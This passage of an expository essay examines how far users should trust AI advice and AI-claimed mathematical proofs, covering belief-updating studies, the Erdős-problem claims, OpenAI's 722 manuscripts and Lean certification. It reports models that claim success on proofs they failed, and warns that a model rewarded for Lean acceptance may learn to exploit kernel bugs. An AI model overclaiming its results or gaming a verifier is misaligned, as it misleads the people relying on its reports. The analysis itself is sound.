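| About 55% | Under 21 | about 47% | 23% |
| 97.6% | Under 21 | 78% | 91% |

People who were unsure changed their beliefs too little, and people who were nearly certain changed theirs too much, though they hardly changed them when the advice agreed. The last column assumes that the assistant's mistakes are independent of the participant's, which is doubtful, since a teenager who looks 25 may fool them both. Allowing for this would bring the odds rule's figures closer to the participants' initial beliefs, so the unsure participants may have underreacted less than the table suggests.

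The nearly certain participants may also have been more sensible than they seem. First guesses were right only 62% of the time, though many were close to 0% or 100%. Someone who suspects she has been overconfident has good reason to become less confident when a second opinion contradicts her. Still, the final beliefs were right only 66% of the time. The assistant was right 76% of the time and did better than 91% of the participants. These people would have done better to follow Zagzebski's advice and replace their judgement with the assistant's.

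People can also learn a source's reliability from experience. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) gave 240 people three tasks of ten questions each: finding grammatical errors, planning day trips and answering questions about pictures. The order of the tasks varied. Participants could answer each question themselves or let an AI assistant do it, and afterwards they saw the correct answer and the assistant's. The assistant's answers were scripted to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures.

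Participants changed their beliefs about the assistant in the right direction, but only about half as much as they should have under Bayes' theorem. Suppose someone expects the assistant to be right 70% of the time, and gives that expectation as much weight as ten observations. She then sees it answer three out of ten questions correctly. Her estimate should drop to 50%, but if she changes it only half as much as she should, it drops to 60%, and she would still give the assistant questions that it usually gets wrong.

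Beliefs about the assistant's accuracy also carried over between tasks. A participant whose belief was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with a belief 3 to 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat this as a mistake, because the tasks were unrelated and a rational user would start afresh. That seems too strict. All three tasks appeared to involve the same system, and a well-made system may well be better at everything. Some carry-over is therefore reasonable, and how much depends on how strongly the system's abilities on different tasks are correlated. The correlation seems weaker for current chatbots than for people, so habits learned from judging people will probably produce too much carry-over.

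Participants' initial beliefs, before they had seen the assistant answer anything, were roughly 8 points higher for each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation. Those who rated higher on knowledge of AI also began with more optimistic expectations.

In both experiments, participants received ready-made advice on a fixed question. Real users have to describe their problem and then make sense of the reply. Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how well users do this. They gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems from a set of ten and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it, such as seeing a doctor or calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned each person to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or any source they chose.

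When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. They did no better than people who used their own sources.

The models had the medical knowledge, but users missed out on much of it because they often left out symptoms that mattered and had to pick the right condition themselves when a model suggested several. A doctor would have asked about the missing symptoms. The 94.9% therefore measures how well a model does with a complete description, and a patient who cites it as a reason to believe her own chatbot may have given that chatbot less information. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking about what a patient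 has left out. But the five models that Sadi and colleagues tested in May 2026 still answered two out of three questions that lacked an essential detail.

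## AI systems claim to have solved open problems

Someone who doubts a chatbot's answer about two medicines can usually look it up. When an AI company announces that its system has solved an open math problem, there is no answer to look up, so anyone who doubts the claim has to read the proof or judge the source. AI companies have made many such announcements since 2025, and experts have checked enough of them to give a rough idea of how often the claims are correct.

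### When a model always claims success

In the spring of 2025, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues gave leading language models the six problems from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, and had experts grade the proofs. Their paper, *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about 25% of the marks and every other model less than 5%. The models consistently claimed to have solved the problems, whereas human contestants usually know when they have failed.

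A model that claims success after every attempt is as likely to claim it after failing as after succeeding, so its claim has a likelihood ratio of 1. The listener's confidence that the model has solved a problem should stay at the share of such problems it solves, which was close to zero for most of these models. If another model solves 60% of the problems and always claims success, its claims are right 60% of the time, but only because it is good at solving the problems.

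That share rose quickly. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) records that an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. An AI system's claim to have solved a problem therefore deserved much more belief in July than in the spring, at least for olympiad problems. Open research problems vary far more in difficulty, and nobody knows in advance which of them are within reach.

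### Ten Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems scattered through his papers, and Thomas Bloom, another mathematician, keeps a public list of them. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, wrote that the company's model GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim. Bloom called it "a dramatic misinterpretation", according to The Decoder, because "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed. The researchers admitted the mistake and deleted most of the posts. A paper on the same work, *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), correctly describes the ten solutions as published work that the model located.

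The listener had two sources. GPT-5 correctly identified papers that solved the problems, which was useful. OpenAI's staff then made a false claim about GPT-5. When a company says that its model has solved an open problem, a listener relies on the company for at least three things: that the argument is correct, that nobody had found it before, and that the model found it without help. Suppose she gives the first a probability of 0.9, the second 0.6 if the first is true, and the third 0.9 if both are true. The probability that all three are true is then about 0.49, even though she is fairly sure that the mathematics is right.

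OpenAI also had a financial incentive to prefer the more impressive reading, because investors will probably pay more for a model that solves problems people could not solve than for one that searches the literature well. That incentive has since grown. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, points out in Information Age (2026) that a reputation for research mathematics could help the company before its planned stock market launch. OpenAI reportedly hopes the launch will value it at up to US$1.4 trillion.

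Laplace's calculation about the witness who had staked money on number 79 applies here, although nobody at OpenAI needed to lie. "Found solutions" can mean "worked out" or "looked up", and people who would benefit from the first meaning are less likely to check whether readers will take it that way. Their interest should reduce a claim's reliability most when outsiders are slow to check it. A company that announces a wrong proof risks humiliation by its rivals within days (Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called the Erdős posts "embarrassing"), but specialists can take much longer to establish whether an idea is new.

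The same weakness appeared in August 2026, when OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* with a Lean certificate for every result. The certificates are strong evidence that the mathematics is correct, but they cannot establish whether an idea is new. OpenAI had said that the problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Experts told Scientific American, however, that two of the most exciting results used ideas from the recent literature without properly citing them.

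When claimed solutions to Erdős problems pass a first screening but still fail, the usual reason seems to be that they aren't new. Researchers went through 700 problems that Bloom listed as open, using an AI system to screen the answers and human experts to evaluate those that passed. They classified 13 problems as addressed. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that five had seemingly new solutions, while the other eight already had solutions in the literature. Liu, who attributes the work to Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia, counts four new ones. So roughly a third of the 13 solutions were new, which is less than 1% of the problems tried.

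Two other cases show why literature searches matter. Erdős problem 397, which GPT-5.2 Pro solved, turned out to be a question from a 2012 test for choosing the Chinese olympiad team. In January 2026, an AI system called Aristotle produced a proof for problem 728. A forum user with a good record of finding earlier solutions to problems that AI had supposedly solved looked for one and found none. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) calls it the first Erdős problem that an AI system is recognised to have solved autonomously, with no earlier solution known. The failed search is evidence that the solution was new, because that user would probably have found an earlier one.

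Larger tallies need more caution. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) surveys papers that claim AI-assisted solutions to open problems. An AI system read how the authors described their own work and decided from that whether each problem counted as solved. The tally therefore measures how often people claim success, and the survey warns that it is not independent verification.

### First Proof

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, avoids most of these difficulties. Its organisers collect research questions that mathematicians have answered but not yet published. The models can't have read the answers, nobody disputes who was first, and at least one person knows a correct proof.

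The first round, in February 2026, consisted of ten lemmas, the intermediate results from which mathematicians build larger theorems. Anyone had a week to try them. OpenAI and Google each posted attempts at all ten. Howlett (2026), in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, reports that five of OpenAI's proofs and six of Google's appeared to be correct, though experts disagreed about one of Google's six. Together they solved as many as eight problems, at least in part. OpenAI had said which of its attempts it trusted, and experts judged one of those incorrect, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*.

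In the organisers' own tests, the best public models had solved only two of the lemmas, and outside groups that connected several models solved one more. The companies may have had better models, but the organisers could not rule out human help. Google said it had given none, and OpenAI said its researchers had sometimes prompted the model to refine or clarify its reasoning.

For the second round, in June, the organisers ran the systems themselves, without human help, and 30 mathematicians assessed the answers. Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, reports that the best of the four systems solved six of the ten problems. That system, from ETH Zurich, used three chatbots to vet and improve ChatGPT's answers. Johnson (2026), in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*, adds that between them, the four systems correctly solved seven of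 the problems. Some of these solutions were flawless and others needed minor revisions.

In the first half of 2026, a proof of a research lemma by one of the best systems had a 50% to 60% chance of passing expert review. Ten problems are too few for a more precise estimate, because a system that solves half of such problems on average would solve six or more out of ten about 38% of the time.

The chance should be lower for a famous open problem, because every First Proof question had already been proved, so a proof of manageable length was certain to exist. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, thought the three unsolved problems tended to be further from anything in the literature. But the June rules excluded unreleased models, and newer systems are stronger. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports a stricter test, with 68 open problems chosen in advance, $300 of computing for each, and formal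 verification of every solution. It concludes that an AI system can now solve interesting open problems on its own.

The wrong answers were also hard to recognise. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, said that the models in the February round had produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage" along with their correct proofs. Howlett describes models that cite a published result as if it were stronger than it is, or that make a crucial mistake deep in a tedious calculation. A weak student's bad proof often looks bad, so even a hurried reader has a fair chance of rejecting it. If a model's bad proofs look like its good ones, a quick reading gives little evidence of whether a proof is correct (its likelihood ratio is close to 1).

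### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems. The claims ranged from narrow technical results to a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) reports, citing OpenAI's own notes, that about 42% of the main results came with a Lean formalisation. Lee gives the number of formalised results as 300, which matches that percentage if each manuscript has one main result.

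Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used. The company also revised 14 others. Some revisions only clarified assumptions or updated a citation, but Lee says several corrected mistakes that had invalidated the results. At the end of November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still reported three withdrawals and 42% formalised. Either few serious errors had come to light since then or nobody had updated the count.

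Three of the 722 manuscripts were withdrawn, which is 0.4%, and including revisions brings the figure to 2.4%. The share of manuscripts with errors is at least this high, because these figures include only errors that someone has found. If, for example, a serious error had a 5% chance of being found on the first day, one discovery would suggest about 20 such errors in the batch. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI says an internal audit found the faults, while Infobae credits outside experts. If OpenAI found them, it was still checking its results after publishing them.

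Liu's notes give a better idea of what careful checking would find. OSVerify, a tool that Liu helped to build, has one AI agent propose errors in a proof and another test whether they are real. It found mistakes in all 11 of the OpenAI preprints it checked, while the official corrections touched one manuscript in 42. That is a large difference, though Liu has an interest in showing that the tool finds things. A mistake need not be fatal to the main result. But even if none of these were, Laplace's rule would put the rate of fatal errors at 1 in 13, or about 8%, and if the true rate were 24%, a sample of 11 would still contain no fatal errors about one time in twenty. The tool may also miss fatal errors that a specialist would see.

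### Choosing 372 results from 4,000 problems

The 4,000 matters because every failed attempt was a chance to publish a wrong proof. If a small share of the flawed attempts get past the model's own checks and the company's, the number of wrong results grows with the number of failures. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that each group of results answers one problem and that the company published every correct solution. The number of wrong results among the 372 then depends on how many flawed attempts got through:

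| Flawed attempts that get through | Correct results | Wrong results | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 368 | 4 | 1% |
| 1% | 335 | 37 | 10% |
| 5% | 181 | 191 | 51% |

These rates are invented, but they show how good the filter has to be. If the model had answered the same 372 problems out of only 400, a filter that let through 5% of the flawed attempts would have produced about one or two wrong results instead of 191. When OpenAI published its ten results in August, the programmer Willison (2026) noticed that it had not said how many other problems it had tried. It gave the total in October, which is a real improvement. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve. Outsiders could then see whether the model had reported that it couldn't solve them or had produced convincing but wrong proofs that somebody at OpenAI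 caught.

International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI published the manuscripts it judged significant enough. This is like keeping only the reports of white balls from Laplace's urn, and it probably makes the published results less reliable than the model's average output. Significant results tend to be surprising, and a source that is right about 95% of routine lemmas may be right about only half of the famous conjectures it claims to solve.

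Selection affects belief in the model's ability differently. Someone who sees 372 successes may expect the model to solve the next problem she gives it. Even if every result is correct, 372 out of 4,000 is a success rate of about 9%. The true rate could be higher, because OpenAI may have held back correct solutions that it thought unimportant.

None of this matters much for a result with a sound formal proof. If Lean accepts a proof, its correctness doesn't depend on how many other problems the model failed to solve. So the 4,000 attempts are mainly a reason to doubt the unformalised results.

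### Formalised and unformalised results

Once a result is formalised, the main remaining question is whether the Lean statement matches the manuscript's claim. Sometimes it doesn't. *LeanReviewBench* (2026) describes one manuscript in the batch whose result is about a two-dimensional complex, a shape built from triangles, while the Lean version leaves out the condition on dimension. OpenAI acknowledges the omission in its notes. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) examined 38 groups of results and labelled 19 as having a formalised main result, but found on closer inspection that the Lean code for some of those covered only part of the claim.

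People make such mistakes too. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes the translation of 50 theorems from a leading journal into Lean. Humans reviewed every statement, but an audit by AI systems then found mistakes in 11 of them, all of which the researchers could fix. Such a mismatch often leaves the theorem intact, but a formalised result should not be treated as certain until someone has compared the formal statement with the original.

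An unformalised result has no such protection, but the lack of a formalisation is only weak evidence that the proof is wrong, because formalising a proof can take far more work than writing it. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an Erdős conjecture about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be the same distance apart. The proof was 18 pages long, and Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* reports that formalising it took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because the proof relied on a deep theorem that nobody had yet formalised in Lean. A correct proof that uses a lot of modern theory may therefore remain unformalised for a long time.

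The overall figure of 42% can also mislead someone interested in a particular subject. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts related to his field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had been checked in Lean.

### Whether to trust the batch

The best reason to trust the results is that OpenAI's recent mathematics has mostly been right. Nine mathematicians checked and explained the disproof of Erdős's conjecture about distances, and all ten of the August results had Lean certificates. Sutherland expects most of the October results to be correct or fixable. OpenAI also claimed less than its headlines suggested. It described the manuscripts as raw research data and warned that some of the unformalised results could contain errors, which makes its claims about the other results easier to believe.

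The argument against believing these claims is that most of the proofs had not had the outside checking that helps make a professional's announcement reliable. A company representative said that about half of the results came out without full verification. OpenAI consulted a panel of mathematicians on how to publish the findings, but the panel did not endorse them. Many of the manuscripts are also hard to check. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI garbage and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Lee's colleague could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. Fewer people will check a badly written proof, even if it is correct.

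Errors can also spread within the batch, since some manuscripts rely on others. The sign error invalidated three papers. If one manuscript has a 5% chance of a fatal flaw and ten others depend on it, a reader who checks three of the ten and finds that they follow correctly from the first has learned nothing about whether the first is flawed.

I would believe almost all of the formalised results once someone has checked that the Lean statements match the claims. An unformalised result on a narrow question is probably right or fixable. I would wait for specialists to check an unformalised proof of a famous conjecture, because such a proof is unlikely to be right to begin with, and selection effects make it less likely still. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thought that OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first, which would have made the batch much easier to judge.

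A theorem may be true even if a disputed proof of it is wrong. One manuscript from October contains a disputed proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. This follows at once from the Riemann hypothesis, so if the proof of the hypothesis announced in November 2026 is right, the result is true even if the October proof is wrong.

### Asking another AI system

A reader who cannot judge a manuscript may ask a second model. Lee tried this with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and its review described at least one of the high-profile results as "a serious hallucination" that nobody should cite without an expert audit. How much weight this verdict deserves depends on how often the model rejects correct proofs. Suppose it rejects 80% of flawed manuscripts but also 40% of sound ones that are badly written. A reader who was 80% sure of the result should then drop to 67% after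 a rejection, which is a reason to check the result more closely but far from a refutation. An older model might reject a proof because it could not follow it.

Najib Idrissi, a mathematician at Université Paris Cité, writes in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026) that he routinely gives a promising argument to two or three other models, asks them to find what is wrong with it, and then reads it critically himself. He finds their objections useful but does not treat their agreement as independent confirmation, because models learn from much of the same text and may all have picked up the same misconception.

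A simple formula shows how much this matters. Suppose that every model approves a correct proof, and that each approves a flawed one with probability f. With probability s, the flaw falls in a shared blind spot or outside it for all the models together, so they all give the same verdict. Otherwise each judges independently. If n models approve the proof,

likelihood ratio = 1 / (sf + (1 − s)fⁿ)

In this model s is also the correlation between any two models' errors. With f at an illustrative 20% and a prior of 50%, belief in the proof rises as follows:

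| Models that approve | Independent errors (s = 0) | Some shared errors (s = 0.2) | Many shared errors (s = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 95.6% | 90.6% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 96.2% | 90.9% |

Without shared errors, three approvals have a likelihood ratio of 125. When s is 0.5, the ratio is 9.6. Seven more approvals would raise it only slightly, and no number could raise it above 10, because the term sf doesn't shrink as n grows.

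There is some evidence that the correlation is substantial. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among the wrong answers to a four-option question, they would have agreed a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors, even when the models came from different companies. These figures are for short questions and cannot simply be used as s in the formula, because missing the same flaw in a long proof is a different kind of mistake.

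Liu describes a number theory paper that Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, reviewed for 12 rounds without finding an error. OSVerify then found one. If each round had independently had even a 50% chance of catching the error, all 12 would have missed it only about once in 4,000 papers, so these reviewers evidently tended to miss this kind of error. OSVerify used GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model than Astra, so it probably succeeded because it searched differently.

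Models can also agree because they have read the same thing. If a second chatbot searches the web, finds the company's announcement and repeats it, the listener has heard one source twice. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, show that a correct Bayesian calculation ignores such repetitions, but that two small language models counted them as evidence. After ordinary training on the task, eight reports that only repeated earlier evidence shifted one model's odds by a factor of about 2.7 on average. Extra training designed to correct this cut the factor to about 1.1. Chatbots that read one another's verdicts before giving their own may therefore become more confident than their evidence justifies.

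Second opinions still have some value. The ETH system that did best in June relied on them, and it beat ChatGPT working alone. But an objection is more useful than an approval to someone who can follow part of the argument. She has to take an approval on trust, and models' shared blind spots make it weaker evidence. If the objection is that a line uses a theorem outside the conditions in which it holds, she can look up the conditions. If the objection is right, it doesn't matter how reliable the model is or how many others missed the error.

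## AI proofs too long for anyone to read

Someone who can follow part of a proof can check an objection to it herself, but even experts can't do this when a proof is too long for any mathematician to read. This problem is older than AI. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way a greengrocer stacks oranges. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* recounts that twelve referees studied the proof for four years and would say only that they were 99% sure it was correct. Hales then started translating it into a form that a computer could check, which took until 2014.

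In autumn 2026, OpenAI and a mathematician at Anthropic announced results on three of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. All three proofs are hard for people to read, but the announcements gave outsiders very different things to check.

### Three claims and what came with them

The Navier–Stokes problem asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions or whether the flow can break down. OpenAI announced a solution on 8 September. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) noted the next day that the company had put its results fully into Lean, and OpenAI also published a conventional paper. Hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had described progress he had made on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician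 just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that the two announced a stronger solution than OpenAI's on 20 November.

On the same day, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He released a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code, but no paper. The hypothesis is that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, have real part 1/2. The generalised hypothesis extends this to a larger family of functions. Reports differ on which of the two he claimed to have proved. CNA's *From solving to ‘digesting’*, for example, mentions only the generalised one.

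According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), the code covers the ordinary Riemann hypothesis and the generalised hypothesis for all Dirichlet L-functions, but not for wider families of functions. Number theorists use Dirichlet L-functions to study primes that leave a given remainder when divided by a fixed number. Lean's developers and users certified only the ordinary hypothesis in their joint statement. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, checked the theorems for Dirichlet L-functions as well.

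Physicists use the equations of Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The prize problem is to prove that the theory exists as rigorous mathematics and that it predicts no massless particles (the "mass gap"). On 26 October OpenAI claimed to have proved the first part. It kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists, led by David Gross, considered it. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that on 10 November the committee said it was satisfied and published about a million lines of Lean, but still withheld the proof. It released the proof about a month after the announcement, once many people had complained.

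| | Navier–Stokes | Riemann hypothesis | Existence of Yang–Mills theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 8 September | 20 November | 26 October |
| Lean code | Came with the paper | About 17 million lines, public at once | About a million lines, public in November |
| Readable account | A conventional paper | A four-page note | 1,147 pages, secret for about a month |
| Main doubt | Whether the paper contains the proof in the code | What ideas make the proof work | Whether the theorem answers the prize problem |

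### How Lean checks a proof

Before Lean can check anything, somebody has to write the claim in its language. Lean's main library of mathematics, Mathlib, states the Riemann hypothesis in a single line. In words, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. The exception for 1 shows how literal the language is. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean needs a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns an arbitrary one and the statement excludes that point.

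A person or an AI system writes the proof, using shortcuts such as "simplify both sides". A large program called the elaborator expands these into a complete series of elementary steps. A much smaller program, the kernel, checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by the rules of logic. Xataka compares the kernel to an auditor, who can tell whether a company's accounts balance without understanding its business.

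Suppose n is an even number, so n = 2k for some whole number k. To show that n² is also even, a proof has to supply a whole number m and show that n² = 2m. If the proof supplies 2k², both sides equal 4k² and the kernel accepts the step. If it supplies k² by mistake, one side is 4k² and the other is 2k², and the kernel rejects the proof. A proof with a hundred million steps takes longer to check, but the kernel checks every step the same way.

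Most mistakes in the elaborator do no harm, because the kernel rejects the bad steps they produce. The kernel could also have a bug, but it is small enough for other programmers to write their own versions. Lean can export the expanded proof as a plain data file for these independent kernels to read. As Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains, a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another written in a different programming language.

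Alpöge's proof went through all of this within about two days. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same export file. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that a rebuild on an offline machine matched all of the file's more than 61.5 billion bytes. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* adds that the independent kernel nanoda accepted the file in about 28 minutes, and another, con-leche, in just over three.

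On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed "full confidence" in the proof and certified that the proof and the formal statement were correct. The non-profit organisation that develops Lean endorsed the certification. It has an interest in Lean's reputation, but readers don't have to rely on its word because anyone with enough computing power can repeat the checks. The certification lists Lean's official kernel among the kernels that had accepted the exported file, but *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reported a day later that the official kernel was still checking the whole file. The discrepancy matters little because the official kernel had already accepted each of the 175,187 modules separately.

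### What a reader still has to trust

A kernel confirms that a formal statement follows from the axioms. To conclude that Alpöge has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a reader also has to trust that the statement says what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis, that nobody added an axiom, and that the kernel is sound. If she wants to learn from an accompanying paper, she has to trust that it contains the same argument as the code.

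**The statement** is the hardest of these for a machine to check. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes it as a translation that a person has to read. Human reviewers can miss mistakes in such translations, as the last section's audit of journal theorems showed. The Riemann hypothesis is an unusually safe case, because other people had written the formal statement long before there was a proof to certify. Loeffler and Stoll's *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that produced it. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is exactly this statement. Sutherland also tested whether the proof would yield other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis, a test that might have exposed a badly worded definition.

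**An added axiom** is easier to find. A file can declare axioms beyond the three standard ones Mathlib uses, and in the worst case the extra axiom could be the theorem itself. An author can also write "sorry" in place of a missing step, and Lean will provisionally accept it. A single command lists everything a theorem assumes, and Sutherland found that each of the five main theorems assumes only the three standard axioms.

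**The soundness of the kernel** is a more serious worry than it was a year ago. In July 2026 the release notes of Lean (2026) disclosed a bug that let a malicious program make the official kernel accept any theorem, including a contradiction. Ramana Kumar, who discovered the bug, showed that the same false proof could also exploit a bug in nanoda, another proof checker. Lean's lead developer, quoted on skybrian-links.exe.xyz, said that a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, passed both the official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda. The two bugs were unrelated. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI model involved had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

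Checking a proof with several independent kernels protects much better against accidents than against cheating. Suppose an honest mistake has a one-in-a-million chance of slipping through a bug in any given kernel. If the bugs are independent, it has a one-in-a-trillion chance of getting past two kernels. Someone trying to cheat can look for bugs and build a proof around them, so they only need each kernel to contain a bug they can find. If the chance of that is 10% per kernel, they can beat two kernels 1% of the time. A company that trains a model by rewarding it whenever Lean accepts its proofs may unintentionally train it to cheat in this way.

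The checks on Alpöge's proof were run on the exported file, so that any malicious code in the original could not interfere with them. Con-leche and another checker, con-ron, also come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is consistent. This gives much better protection than a third or fourth ordinary kernel would, although people still have to trust the computers that run the checkers.

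In September the security company Trail of Bits found a bug outside Lean's kernel that made Lean display blue tick marks beside a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) says that every stable version up to 4.33.1 had the bug. A screenshot of a successful check is therefore weak evidence, and it matters whether anyone has re-checked the exported proof.

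### Which risk is largest

The table gives invented chances of each kind of failure for two certified theorems. In the first case, the people who claim the result wrote the formal statement themselves, and only the official kernel has checked the proof. In the second, the statement was already in Mathlib and several kernels have accepted the proof.

| What could be wrong | Authors' own statement, one kernel | Statement from Mathlib, several kernels |
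|---|---|---|
| The statement differs from the problem | 5% | 0.1% |
| The code adds an axiom or skips a step | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| The kernel accepted a false proof | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| Total | 5.6% | 0.12% |

Most of the risk in both columns comes from the statement. In the first column, a perfect kernel would reduce the total only from 5.6% to 5.1%, while a second team that caught half of the bad statements would reduce it to 3.1%. A day spent checking a new certificate is therefore probably best spent reading the definitions. This takes some expertise, but far less than reading the proof, because the statement of a famous problem usually fits on a page or two even if the proof has millions of lines.

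News reports tend to concentrate on the kernel. Understanding AI writes that Alpöge's proof could be wrong only if all the checkers have unnoticed bugs, which overlooks the first row. Before the checks had finished, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard told The New York Times that he was "98 or 99 percent certain" of the proof, according to PopCrush's *Mathematician Claims AI Helped Crack Math's Most Infamous Unsolved Problem*. His one caution, in the report that Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* reposted, was that a Lean proof has to prove "the thing that you want it to be proving". Sutherland has since put the chance of a problem at "approximately zero".

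These totals don't include the chance that a paper doesn't match its code. If 20% of long AI-written papers differed in substance from their code, then for the first column, a reader who studied the paper would have about a one in four chance of encountering some problem, though the theorem itself would be about 94% likely to be correct.

### What the Navier–Stokes and Yang–Mills proofs prove

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof has this kind of mismatch. On 6 October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge published a study showing that the Lean code does not match the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, so the problem is unlikely to be fatal. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

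If that is right, the code still proves the theorem, but the certificate no longer supports the paper's argument. The argument might still be good, but a reader should judge it as she would any unformalised manuscript. This matters most to a mathematician who wants to adapt the paper's method, because she would be relying on an argument that no kernel has checked.

People have also argued about whether a solution in which an outside force acts on the fluid answers the intended problem. Under the official description, by the mathematician Charles Fefferman, a proof that smooth solutions always exist must assume no outside force, but a proof that they can break down may include any smooth force the prover chooses. A breakdown with a force therefore satisfies the official wording, but it leaves open whether a fluid can break down without one, which a physicist may well have thought was the question.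 Lean can check a proof of either version, but people have to decide which version they wanted.

The same problem is more serious for Yang–Mills theory. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Peter Woit, the mathematical physicist who has also criticised Mochizuki's proof, quotes the official problem description by Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten. It excludes "weak existence" unless the author also establishes properties of the resulting theory, such as the mass gap. Woit says OpenAI has proved only weak existence.

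Mathematicians prove weak existence by constructing a sequence of approximations and using a compactness argument to show that some of them must converge to a limit. For example, an infinite list of numbers between 0 and 1 must cluster around at least one value, but the argument doesn't establish whether that value is 0. A compactness argument about Yang–Mills theory could likewise leave important properties of the limit unknown.

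The committee, whose five members include Jaffe, judged that OpenAI's model had solved the first part of the problem. Witten called the proof a "very important milestone". Their standing carries some weight, since a person who helped write a problem is a good witness to what he meant by it. But Woit relies on a sentence that anyone can read, and answering him requires saying which properties of the limit the Lean theorem establishes. Until someone does that, an outsider can be fairly confident that the formal theorem follows from the axioms but much less confident that it solves half of a Millennium problem.

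### A student's certificate and a professor's

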